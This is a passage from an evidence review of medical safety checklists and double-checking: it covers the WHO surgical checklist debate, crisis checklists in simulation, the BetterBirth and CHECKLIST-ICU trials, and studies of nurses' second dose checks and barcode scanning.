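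The published percentages imply that about 15 per cent of those 820 operations had complications, which is also well below the original 19.9 per cent. Completing part of the list may help, but the team did not use it at all in a quarter of those operations, so some of the improvement may have had another cause.

Haynes and Gawande cite the other large results, from South Carolina and Scotland, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate in the *BMJ* by Urbach, Dimick and colleagues. South Carolina offered its hospitals a voluntary programme with coaching and team training. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22 per cent in the hospitals that completed it, but there was no effect statewide. In Scotland, a national safety programme promoted the checklist, and deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 per cent. Deaths among patients who had no operation did not fall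 in the same way.

| Place and year of the study | Design | Deaths | Patients or operations with complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide, 2009 | Before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Six Dutch hospitals, 2010 (SURPASS) | Before and after, with comparison hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 15.4% to 10.6% |
| Ontario, 2014 | Before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
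| Two Norwegian hospitals, 2015 | Stepped-wedge trial | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Ontario, children, 2016 | Before and after | Counted with complications | 4.08% to 4.12%, not significant |
| South Carolina, 2017 | Hospitals that completed the programme, against the rest | 22% lower; no effect statewide | – |
| Scotland, 2019 | Trend over time, against patients without surgery | 39% lower | – |

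The complication rates are not comparable from row to row, since the studies used different definitions and included different kinds of surgery.

### Why the results differ

Chance explains part of the gap. The first study's percentages represent only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after, which is compatible with a fall in the death rate of anywhere from roughly 18 to 65 per cent. Ontario's result is compatible with a fall of up to 20 per cent. These ranges barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

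Bias probably explains more. Staff at the eight hospitals knew about the study and may have been more careful because of it. Haynes and colleagues found much the same results whether or not a data collector was in the operating room. But when no collector was there, the surgical teams, who also knew about the study, filled in the data sheets themselves. A general trend is a less convincing explanation, because the study took under a year and American surgical data showed no similar change in 2007.

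Hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them. Among Ontario's 101 hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after the checklist was introduced and three had significantly more. If the checklist did nothing, chance would produce two or three of each. If only the six hospitals that improved had published their results, all six studies would have been favourable.

Combining the studies does not remove this problem. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) reviewed three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist. In their pooled estimates, deaths were 23 to 25 per cent lower with the checklist and complications were 27 to 44 per cent lower. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and the meta-analyses did not properly account for the possible effect of unpublished results. González Mariño rated confidence in all three as critically low, the lowest grade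 on the scale.

In their half of the *BMJ* debate, Haynes and Gawande object that Urbach and colleagues measured Ontario's results too soon, because a whole population of hospitals takes time to adopt a checklist properly. This is plausible, but Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results. In the eight-hospital study, data collection resumed in the first week of checklist use, and the improvement appeared within months. If the Ontario hospitals needed longer, it must be because they were using the list less well.

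A third explanation is that Ontario's surgery was already too safe to improve much. Its death rate before the checklist, 0.71 per cent, was lower than the rate in the eight hospitals after they adopted it. Over 60 per cent of Ontario's operations were day surgery, and a fifth were eye operations. AHRQ PSNet's summary of the Ontario study suggests that checklists may not work when the complication rate is below a certain level.

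If low risk had hidden a large benefit in the Ontario data, the benefit should have appeared among high-risk patients. Deaths after emergency surgery fell from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent, and deaths among inpatients from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent. These are relative falls of 9 and 8 per cent, about the same as for all patients. Low risk limits how many lives a checklist can save, but it does not explain why the relative fall was so much smaller in Ontario than in the first study.

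Ontario's complication figures are also weak because they come from administrative records. If hospital coders missed the same share of complications before and after the checklist was introduced, the relative change would be unaffected, but wrong codes or a change in coding habits could hide an improvement. Day-surgery patients' odds of a complication were two and a half times as high afterward, which hints at a coding problem because the checklist is unlikely to have caused such an increase. The death figures are much less open to these errors.

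### Ticked boxes

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98 per cent after that. A coordinator at the hospital, often a nurse, usually judged whether the team had completed it. The province did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme.

Video recordings show that such figures can be unreliable. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, compared what teams wrote down with what they did during 212 operations on blood vessels at one hospital. The teams recorded 95.5 per cent of the time-out items as complete, but the videos showed that they had completed only 46.8 per cent. The two figures roughly matched only for the patient's name. More experienced surgeons were less likely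 to start the time-out or to do it thoroughly.

*Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings of 7,243 operations at seven North American teaching hospitals. Teams held a time out in 98.4 per cent of them, almost exactly the rate that Ontario's hospitals reported, but introduced themselves in only 42.6 per cent and held the debriefing at the end in 62.3 per cent. Teams that did the introductions went through 31 per cent of the prompts and the others 19 per cent, or about a quarter overall. A hospital that counted only time outs could therefore truthfully report 98 per cent compliance even if its teams skipped most of the prompts.

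The introductions may encourage people to take the rest of the list seriously. It is just as likely that careful teams do both.

Compliance varies a good deal from place to place. *Does the surgical safety checklist need a co-pilot?*, a Danish video study of 45 gynaecological operations, found that the team did the sign in and time out every time and the sign out in 80 per cent of cases. At a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, staff did not fill in the checklist at all for 38 per cent of emergency operations, according to *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026).

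The benefit formula shows how far poor compliance could explain Ontario's result. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47 per cent, as in the first study, and teams do half of it, deaths should fall by about 23 per cent, which is just outside the range that Ontario's data allow. The first study also found a 36 per cent fall in complications. If that effect is also real, half compliance should produce a fall of 18 per cent, but the largest fall within Ontario's confidence interval is 10 per cent. Compliance would have to be below 30 per cent to produce a fall that small, which is possible given the North American recordings.

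This assumes that each item contributes equally and that the first study measured the effect correctly. Even in that study's hospitals, 43 per cent of patients still missed at least one of the six steps. Poor compliance can therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Comparing operations with and without a completed checklist may not settle whether the checklist works. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole list in 39 per cent of operations. In those operations, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower than before the hospital introduced the checklist. When teams completed none of it, the odds were 57 per cent higher than before.

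Skipping a checklist cannot make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. A more likely explanation is that staff skip it in emergencies, as in Nepal, when patients are most likely to die. If so, the patients who had a full checklist would have done better even without it.

*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* reviewed 300 studies and found that only 38 per cent gave any description of how staff completed the checklist. In those studies, the benefits for staff, such as better communication, were clearer than the benefits for patients.

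### The 2019 debate

The *BMJ* invited David Urbach and Alex Haynes, who led the two best-known studies, to debate whether the checklist was being hyped. Urbach and Justin Dimick, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, argued that it was. Haynes and Gawande, who receives royalties from his writing on checklists, disagreed.

Urbach and Dimick call the checklist's public success "a triumph of selection bias over rigorous implementation science". They note that studies counting every patient, as in Ontario and across South Carolina, find no effect on deaths. The striking effects appear when researchers select hospitals that completed a programme or patients whose checklist was complete, and those hospitals and patients differ from the rest in ways that also affect survival.

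Haynes and Gawande expect critics to say that such studies merely identify hospitals that were going to improve, and write, "We do not disagree." They reply that even a motivated team needs a tool, and that the checklist is one of the best available. This is a reasonable defence of using the list, but in making it they give up the claim that the list alone produced the falls in deaths.

Their best evidence comes from Scotland, because it covers the whole country and not just successful hospitals. The 39 per cent fall in deaths also occurred only among surgical patients, which makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. Urbach and Dimick do not discuss the Scottish result, but their warning that surgical deaths have been falling for years applies to it, because safer techniques or better anaesthesia would also reduce deaths only among surgical patients. The Scottish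 programme also included measures other than the checklist.

Urbach and Dimick also find it hard to see how the checklist would reduce deaths. Modern hospitals already required most of its steps, and nobody has shown that any one of them reduces surgical deaths by itself. Haynes and Gawande reply that the checklist works by improving communication. They say that the South Carolina hospitals where teamwork improved most had the largest falls in deaths. This fits their explanation, but well-run hospitals might improve in both respects for other reasons.

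Urbach and Dimick both want hospitals to keep using the checklist because it helps teams work together and gives nurses a larger role, but they object to telling tired clinicians that it halves deaths.

### What the checklist probably does

The checklist almost certainly does not halve deaths in well-equipped hospitals. Under ordinary conditions in Ontario, it probably did not reduce deaths by more than about a fifth. Even in the first study, the fall in deaths at the four richer hospitals, from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, could have been due to chance.

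It is still quite possible that the checklist reduces deaths slightly, which would be worthwhile. If the entire fall in deaths in Ontario was real and due to the checklist, it saved about one patient in 1,700. At five minutes per operation, that is about 140 hours of a surgical team's time for each life saved.

There is better reason to believe that the checklist reduces complications when teams actually go through it. The Norwegian trial, which had a stronger design than most studies, found a large fall in complications, and the list addresses late antibiotics, a known cause of infection. The trial's figure of 38 per cent is probably too high as a general estimate, given that it had only five clusters and that outcomes also improved in operations where staff had not completed the list. Ontario's near-zero result is a better guide to what happens when a government tells hospitals to adopt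 a checklist and report using it. AHRQ PSNet's summary of the Norwegian trial attributes the trial's success to a structured introduction, which Ontario did not require.

The benefit may be considerably larger in poorer hospitals. At the four poorer hospitals in the first study, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent and complications from 11.7 to 6.8 per cent. Staff there had been missing far more of the basic steps, so they had more to correct with the same checklist.

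A large trial comparing the checklist with no checklist is now hard to imagine, because so many countries use the checklist routinely. González Mariño advises against randomised studies for this reason. Researchers are instead testing ways to use the checklist better. Turley, Kogut and colleagues, in *Adapting the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist to High-Income Settings*, plan to reintroduce it at three hospitals and measure whether teams use it more meaningfully. Another group has given patients their own checklist, with 26 items for before the operation and 22 for after. *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy* (2026) describes part of that stepped-wedge trial, in which patients use the list to ask staff about anything they have not been told.

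## Trials in which checklists changed behaviour but not deaths

Few studies of the surgical checklist have used randomly assigned groups and measured both staff behaviour and patient survival. Two large trials have done this with other checklists, one for childbirth in India and one for intensive care in Brazil. In both, staff did more of the recommended steps, but the death rate was about the same as in the comparison group. An earlier experiment with checklists for surgical emergencies had a much more striking result, but it took place in a simulator.

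### Emergencies in a simulator

In 1924, the Philadelphia surgeon William Wayne Babcock proposed hanging a list of steps for cardiac arrest on the operating-room wall and drilling the staff in it. Few hospitals took up the idea over the next 60 years. A list could help because, although large hospitals see such crises regularly, each doctor or nurse sees very few and has to recall the steps under stress.

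*Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 crisis checklists and the trial that tested them, first published in 2013. Seventeen operating-room teams from three hospitals in the Boston area handled 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had the checklists for a randomly chosen half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. Three doctors watched videos of the simulations and scored whether the teams carried out 47 key steps. Teams missed 23 per cent of the steps from memory and 6 per cent with the checklists, and every team did better with them.

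Some of the lapses could have killed a real patient. Hoffman's *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* reports that one team working from memory took more than ten minutes to pace a dangerously slow heart because the current was set too low. Relias Media's *Checklist improves crisis management* reports a delay of over a minute and a half, without a checklist, in starting chest compressions on a patient whose heart had stopped pumping.

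A simulator is well suited to finding an effect like this because researchers can stage emergencies on demand. Each team was compared with itself, so differences in skill between teams cancelled out. The checklists lay next to the anaesthetic machine and at the nurse's desk, and the teams expected a crisis. The scored steps came from published guidelines, as the items on a good checklist do, so the trial largely measured whether people followed the checklist.

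The simulator study could not measure whether a team would use a checklist in a real emergency, choose the right one, or save more patients by following it. Even in the simulator, some people started with the checklist but put it down as the crisis went on.

Gawande and colleagues later placed the checklists in real operating rooms and surveyed staff at two American organisations six to nine months afterwards. Of the 645 people who replied, 110 (17 per cent) had used the checklists in at least one case. Those 110 were only about 3 per cent of everyone invited, and people who had used the checklists were probably more willing to reply. The survey did not measure patient outcomes.

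There is still little evidence from real emergencies. Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, cite interviews with anaesthetists about crises in 69 patients. When the anaesthetists used a manual of crisis checklists, the manual led them to notice and correct an omission in 59 per cent of cases. When they did not use it, they recalled an omission or delay in 56 per cent. These figures are consistent with the simulator results, but they rely on the anaesthetists' memories. For cardiac arrests in children, *Adherence to guideline recommendations in the management of pediatric cardiac arrest* cites a systematic review that found no studies of such aids with real patients.

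One trial randomised 262 critically ill adults who needed a breathing tube. Reading a checklist aloud before the procedure did not improve their outcomes. University of Maryland Emergency Medicine argues in a commentary that this result leaves it largely unclear whether the checklist helps, because many doctors in the comparison group already followed the steps on the list.

Dryver and colleagues planned a study in a Swedish emergency department in which a nurse would read out the relevant checklist after the team had decided on its treatment, and record anything the team added as a result. Specialists would then judge whether the additions were appropriate. This would show whether the checklist improves decisions about real patients, but the study is not designed to show whether more of them survive.

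### Childbirth in Uttar Pradesh

The WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist has 28 items, which birth attendants go through at four moments: when the woman arrives, just before she pushes, within an hour of the birth, and before she goes home. *Effectiveness of the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program* describes "dramatic improvements" in how often staff did the steps during a pilot in southern India. The BetterBirth trial then tested whether the checklist saved lives.

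Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, paired 120 similar government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the checklist and a coach. The coaches, who were nurses, made an average of 42 day-long visits to each facility over eight months, twice a week at first and monthly by the end. They encouraged staff to use the checklist and helped them work out why they were missing steps. The programme provided paper copies of the checklist but no drugs, equipment or clinical training.

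Independent nurses watched births at 15 of the facility pairs and recorded how many of 18 steps the staff completed. The researchers also learned what happened to 157,145 women and their babies in the week after birth, mostly through callers who did not know which facilities had coaches.

| | Coached facilities | Comparison facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done, 2 months after the start | 73% | 42% |
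| Steps done, 12 months after the start | 62% | 44% |
| Death or severe harm within 7 days of birth | 15.1% | 15.3% |

The last row counts stillbirths, deaths of mothers and babies, and severe illness in the mother. Most of these events are illnesses that the women reported themselves, such as heavy bleeding or seizures. Poor recall could have obscured a difference in illness, but it is unlikely to have hidden a difference in deaths, and there was no significant difference in deaths either. About 47 babies in every 1,000 were stillborn or died within a week, far more than the researchers had expected, so a low death rate does not explain the result.

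### Daily rounds in Brazil

The Brazilian trial, CHECKLIST-ICU, used a checklist for all of a patient's daily care. In *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists*, Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues randomised 118 intensive care units, half to the checklist programme and half to their usual routine, and followed 6,761 patients in 2014.

On weekday rounds, a nurse read the checklist aloud and the team answered. It covered 11 aspects of care, including whether the patient still needed each catheter, how deeply sedated they were and whether they were ready to come off the ventilator. The team wrote down goals for the day, and in the afternoon a nurse contacted the doctor on call about any that were still open. The units also received monthly feedback and reminders by text message. Critical Care Reviews gives the detailed results in its summary of the trial:

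| Measure | Checklist units | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a urinary catheter | 62.8% | 74.8% |
| Days with a central line | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Ventilator days with small, lung-protecting breaths | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Ventilator days without deep sedation | 40.5% | 35.0% |
| Days with adequate prevention of blood clots | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Staff who rated teamwork positively | 53.8% | 45.8% |
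| Patients who died in hospital within 60 days | 32.9% | 34.8% |

After adjusting for how ill patients were on arrival, the odds of death were 2 per cent higher with the checklist (95 per cent confidence interval from 18 per cent lower to 26 per cent higher). The unadjusted death rate was slightly lower with the checklist, but patients in those units were less ill on arrival.

Some of the improvements in care may also be due to chance. Cavalcanti and colleagues tested 20 secondary outcomes, and six improved significantly. Even if the programme had no effect, 20 tests would be expected to produce one significant result by chance. Medical Xpress' *Multifaceted quality improvement intervention does not reduce risk of death in ICUs* (2016) reports that only the fall in urinary catheter use remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

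### Why deaths did not fall

In India, the new habits faded once the coaches left. Two months into the programme, attendants used the checklist in 57 per cent of observed admissions. At 12 months, four months after the last coaching visit, they used it in 17 per cent. The share of women who received oxytocin, a drug that reduces bleeding, soon after the birth fell from 80 to 54 per cent. But fading does not explain the trial's result, because Semrau and colleagues found no difference between coached and uncoached facilities even while the coaches were still coming twice a week.

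*Unpacking the null* (Delaney, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports a possible exception in the third of facilities with the fewest births, where it estimates 17 deaths per 1,000 babies with intensive coaching and 38 without. The gap disappeared when coaching visits became less frequent. Staff in quiet facilities may have had more time to learn the 28 steps, or a coach may find it easier to win over a small team. However, after the trial had failed, the researchers went looking for groups of facilities where the programme might have worked, and they left out patients whom the facilities had referred elsewhere. Because there was no difference overall, a benefit this large in small facilities also suggests that some larger ones did worse with coaching, which nobody has explained.

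Fading can't explain the Brazilian result, because the programme ran until the end of the trial. The researchers suggest that six months, the limit set by the funder and the heads of the units, may have been too short. More time might have changed the staff's habits further, but the changes they did make probably wouldn't need years to affect deaths, since better ventilation or lighter sedation should help the patients being treated at the time.

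The Brazilian staff went through the checklist on 91 of every 100 patient-weekdays, a far better record than the surgical teams had in the North American recordings. But although staff asked about blood clots almost every weekday, their patients received adequate clot prevention no more often than patients in the other units.

Low compliance with the steps themselves is a stronger explanation in India. Even with coaching, attendants cleaned their hands properly in only 35 per cent of births, and only 19 per cent of babies stayed skin-to-skin with their mothers for an hour. Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, suggest that deaths may fall only once compliance passes a threshold. Death rates were lowest where attendants did more than 85 per cent of the steps, which happened in fewer than a fifth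 of the births they analysed. They add that programmes in Namibia and two other Indian states passed 85 per cent and reported substantially fewer deaths. But facilities that complete nearly every step are probably better in other ways too, which could explain some of the difference in deaths.

In the same analysis, across 3,274 observed births, each additional step completed from a set of 13 was associated with 18 per cent lower odds that the baby would be stillborn or die within a week. If the steps themselves had caused this difference, the trial could hardly have failed to reduce deaths. The coached attendants' lead of 31 percentage points, or about four more steps out of 13, would have cut the odds of death by 55 per cent (1 − 0.82⁴). Even the 18-point lead at 12 months would have cut them by 37 per cent. Most of the association must therefore have another source, such as better-run facilities,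 or emergencies in which staff had no time for the list.

Looking at one step at a time can be even more misleading. Babies whom staff weighed were only a third as likely to die as the others, because staff rarely weigh a baby who has already died.

Missing drugs and skills probably mattered in India too. Coached attendants measured blood pressure more often but gave no more magnesium sulphate, which prevents seizures in women whose blood pressure is dangerously high. Delaney and colleagues found that facilities with more medicines and supplies in stock did not have fewer deaths, which is evidence against shortages as the main cause. But stock counts don't show whether staff knew when and how to use what they had. The facilities also performed caesareans in only one or two of every 1,000 births, so a woman who needed one depended on reaching another hospital in time.

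Checklists can fail when staff lack the skill to carry out the steps. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports that checklists made no significant difference to how primary-care staff handled simulated emergencies in their own clinics. The staff used the adrenaline injector, a pen-like device for severe allergic reactions, incorrectly in 76 per cent of instances. The Boston teams were operating-room professionals who already knew how to do almost everything on their lists, which may be why the lists helped them so much.

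In Brazil, the most likely explanation is that the checklist changed steps that have little effect on deaths. The clearest improvement was in the use of urinary catheters, but the checklist units still recorded 158 catheter-related urinary infections, compared with 151 in the other units. Central-line infections were equally common in both groups, at 8.3 per 1,000 catheter-days, slightly above Michigan's average before the Keystone project. The checklist units therefore had many central-line infections left to prevent, but their patients had central lines on almost as many days as patients in the other units.

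Semrau and colleagues argue that the childbirth steps are still worth doing, because each has its own evidence, which for hand-washing goes back to the 1840s. They are right that the trial does not refute that evidence. It tested a programme that got staff to do more of the steps, some of them badly or too late, and the programme produced no detectable benefit.

### From many more steps to a few more lives

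A large improvement in how often staff follow a checklist can produce a much smaller reduction in deaths, as a short calculation shows. Of 10,000 babies in facilities like those in Uttar Pradesh, about 470 are stillborn or die within a week. Suppose that 40 per cent of these deaths, or 188, have causes that the checklist addresses, while the rest result from problems such as extreme prematurity or a caesarean that came too late. Suppose also that following the steps would prevent 30 per cent of the 188, or about 56.

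Coaching raises the share of steps done by 31 percentage points, not from none to all, so it prevents about 31 per cent of those 56 deaths, or 17. Once the difference shrinks to 18 points, it prevents 10. Doing nearly three-quarters of the steps instead of two-fifths is a large change in how staff work, but deaths fall by less than 4 per cent at first and by about 2 per cent later. The 40 and 30 per cent figures are invented, but doubling either would still leave the fall below 8 per cent.

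The same arithmetic applies to the Brazilian trial. The checklist raised the use of small, lung-protecting breaths by 8.6 percentage points. If these breaths prevent one in ten deaths among patients who would otherwise not get them, deaths among all ventilated patients would fall by less than 1 per cent.

Neither trial could have detected effects this small. BetterBirth's planners hoped for a 15 per cent fall in deaths and severe harm. The confidence interval runs from a 17 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so it only just includes a benefit that large. The trial covered a large number of births, but the rate of harm varied as much as tenfold between facilities, which made the result only about as precise as if the researchers had randomised 2,800 individual women. With that precision, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall only if the fall was about 22 per cent or more.

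CHECKLIST-ICU was designed to detect a fall in deaths from 30 to 24 per cent, which would be a very large effect for any intensive care treatment. Its data make a benefit that large unlikely, but they are compatible with the checklist saving one patient in every 100. Detecting that benefit would take about 70,000 patients, ten times as many as took part, even if researchers could randomise patients individually. Detecting the difference of 17 babies in 10,000 would take about 450,000 births.

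## A second nurse to check the dose

The checklists in India and Brazil mainly reminded staff of steps they might otherwise have skipped. A reminder doesn't help a nurse who has done every step but misplaced a decimal point in the dose. Many hospitals therefore require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the patient receives them. Unlike a flight attendant in the cockpit, the second nurse has much the same training as the first and should be able to recognise a wrong dose.

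Giving the drug is the last step, so nobody later in the process can catch a mistake. Drugs such as insulin, heparin and chemotherapy can do great harm at the wrong dose, and nurses often have to calculate a child's dose from the child's weight. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97 per cent of the hospitals that answered required a second check for injected chemotherapy, 85 per cent for intravenous drugs and 83 per cent for children's doses. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors on the ward.

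### What makes a check independent

In an independent dose check, the second nurse must read the prescription, work out the dose and examine the syringe without knowing the first nurse's answer. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives an example of a check that isn't independent. One nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The second nurse now expects 5 units and may read the syringe that way even if it holds 50.

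Researchers call this a primed check. Watching a colleague prepare the dose has the same weakness, because the observer follows the colleague's reasoning instead of starting afresh. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three-quarters of nurses and other practitioners thought it better to do the check together, and only a quarter considered independence essential.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose each nurse misses 10 per cent of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first nurse misses 100. If the two nurses fail independently, the second misses 10 of those 100, and those 10 reach patients. If the second nurse instead misses half of the 100, 50 reach patients. The second check still halves the number of errors that reach patients, but five times as many get through as when the nurses fail independently.

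Testing each nurse separately would not reveal this problem. A second nurse who misses 50 of the 100 errors that the first missed, and 50 of the 900 that the first caught, still misses only 10 per cent overall. Finding out how often both miss the same error requires testing them as a pair. This is true of any two checkers, including two engineers who approve a change at an AI company.

ISMP is more optimistic, citing studies in which independent checks caught up to 95 per cent of errors, which would reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But the studies with that result tested checks of pharmacy work. In other studies it lists, a second person caught 58 per cent of drug errors during anaesthesia, and second nurses in a simulation caught only 15 per cent of cases in which the drug was meant for another patient. When their checklist included verifying the patient's identity, they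 caught 80 per cent.

### What nurses did in a children's hospital

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

The hospital required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, and its policy explained step by step how to do one. Nurses completed a second check for 94 per cent of these doses, but only 36, or 1 per cent of the required number, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse had told the other something about what to expect. As with the surgical checklist, counting completed checks would not have revealed the problem.

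| Second check | Doses | Errors per 100 doses | Doses with a potentially moderate or serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required and done | 3,332 | 72 | 11.3% |
| Required but missing or incomplete | 231 | 71 | 13.4% |
| Optional and done | 416 | 29 | 7.5% |
| Optional and not done | 1,161 | 37 | 6.6% |

The error rates are high because Westbrook and colleagues counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for wrong timing. Most of these errors were minor.

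The required checks made no detectable difference to the odds of an error. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds were 11 per cent lower with a second check, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Only 231 doses lacked a full check, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. There were also too few independent checks to analyse whether they work.

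When the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower if nurses chose to do the check. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for one, which suggests they asked when they were unsure. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and an unhurried nurse may prepare the dose more carefully anyway. The analysis adjusted for multitasking but could not adjust for everything that makes a nurse careful. In the unadjusted figures, only minor errors were less common when nurses did an optional check.

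### Trials and reviews

Earlier research is no more conclusive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated only three as good quality. One of the three, from a Finnish hospital, found 56 per cent lower odds of an error with a double check. Another, a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, found no statistically significant improvement in catching a wrong dose. The third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

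The largest trial took place on three Australian wards for elderly patients and covered 129,234 doses. There were 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. The researchers relied on charts and incident reports, which miss any error that nobody notices. A trial of insulin injections also found fewer errors with a double check, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for each nurse giving many injections. Nurses in the double-check group also reported their own errors, while researchers searched the records for errors in the other group. This probably made double-checking look better than it was.

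In PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP responds that more than half of the studies in the review tested checks on all kinds of drugs, while ISMP recommends them only for selected dangerous ones. The objection is fair, since nurses who check everything have less time to do each check properly. It also means the case for selective checks still lacks good evidence.

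Westbrook cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, deaths, length of stay and reported errors did not increase. These results are reassuring, but a second nurse notices errors that would otherwise go unreported, so removing the check could increase errors without increasing reports.

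The best evidence on truly independent checks comes from a simulation trial that Westbrook's team published in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. Single nurses caught 66 per cent of the errors and pairs caught 78 per cent. If the nurses in a pair had failed independently, and each had been as good as a nurse working alone, they would have missed about 12 per cent (0.34 × 0.34). They missed 22 per cent, so adding the second nurse gave only about half the expected improvement.

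The benefit of a second nurse depended on experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 63 per cent of errors alone and 83 per cent in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 73 per cent alone and 67 per cent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why two nurses miss the same error

ISMP distinguishes errors in one person's thinking, such as a slip in a calculation, from errors that the surroundings make more likely, such as confusing two drugs in similar packaging. A second nurse will rarely make the same slip as the first, but can easily misread the same misleading label. If 50 of 1,000 errors come from a label that everyone misreads, adding a second or third nurse will catch none of those 50.

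A junior nurse may also defer to a senior one. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, cites interviews in which junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior colleagues. Deference can make a nurse drop a justified doubt. In the simulation with 43 pairs, some second nurses wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a concern.

Each nurse may also rely on the other and put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. In the 2026 trial, nurses caught about 10 per cent fewer errors when they checked first in a pair than when they checked alone. This decline explains how adding a competent second nurse can achieve so little. Routine has a similar effect. A cancer centre in Singapore dropped its compulsory checks after concluding that they had become a "ritualistic chant".

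Nurses sometimes check the right step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the problem.

Nurses also tend to skip double-checking the dose calculation, where an independent check should help most. In a British children's hospital that Zhao and colleagues describe, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time.

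### The cost in nursing time

In the Sydney study, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. The hospital required about 1,250 checks a day, which took 133 nurse-hours daily and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. The second nurse also has to leave other work, and patients may wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics.

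In the trial on the wards for elderly patients, double-checking took an extra 17 hours per 1,000 doses and prevented 0.86 errors, or about one error for every 20 hours. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that 1 to 4 per cent of errors in giving drugs harm the patient. At that rate, preventing harm to one patient would take roughly 500 to 2,000 nurse-hours. For a drug so dangerous that a quarter of errors did harm, it would take about 80. The trial probably missed many errors, so the true figures could be quite different, but the ratio between the two kinds of drug would stay the same.

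Double-checking costs the health service in England an estimated £412 million to £1.28 billion a year, according to ISRCTN (2026), the registry entry for a study of how to remove unnecessary checks. The researchers will observe nurses in six clinical services before and after the change. The study is part of a five-year programme (Halligan, 2025) that is due to end with a cluster trial of single-checking, which could provide much better evidence than any study so far.

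### Barcode scanning instead of a second nurse

With barcode scanning, a nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer warns the nurse if the drug, dose or patient does not match the prescription. The computer doesn't get tired or defer to a senior nurse, and it can distinguish vials that look alike because their barcodes differ. It is therefore less likely than a colleague to make the same mistake as the nurse.

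*Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* cites a study in which scanning, together with an electronic drug record, reduced errors other than wrong timing by 41 per cent and potentially harmful errors by 51 per cent. The electronic record may account for part of the reduction. According to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, four systematic reviews suggest that scanning reduces errors in drug, dose, patient and route, but the results vary considerably between studies.

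Few studies directly compare a second nurse's check with other methods. In a study of 12 rural American hospitals cited by Koyama and colleagues, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double check, compared with 16 of 23 with a single check and 4 of 12 with barcode scanning. The numbers are very small, and the hospitals did not assign the methods at random.

Barcode scanning takes less time than having a second nurse check the dose. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* summarises earlier research which found that nurses spent the same time or less giving drugs after hospitals introduced scanning, though that research compared it with paper records.

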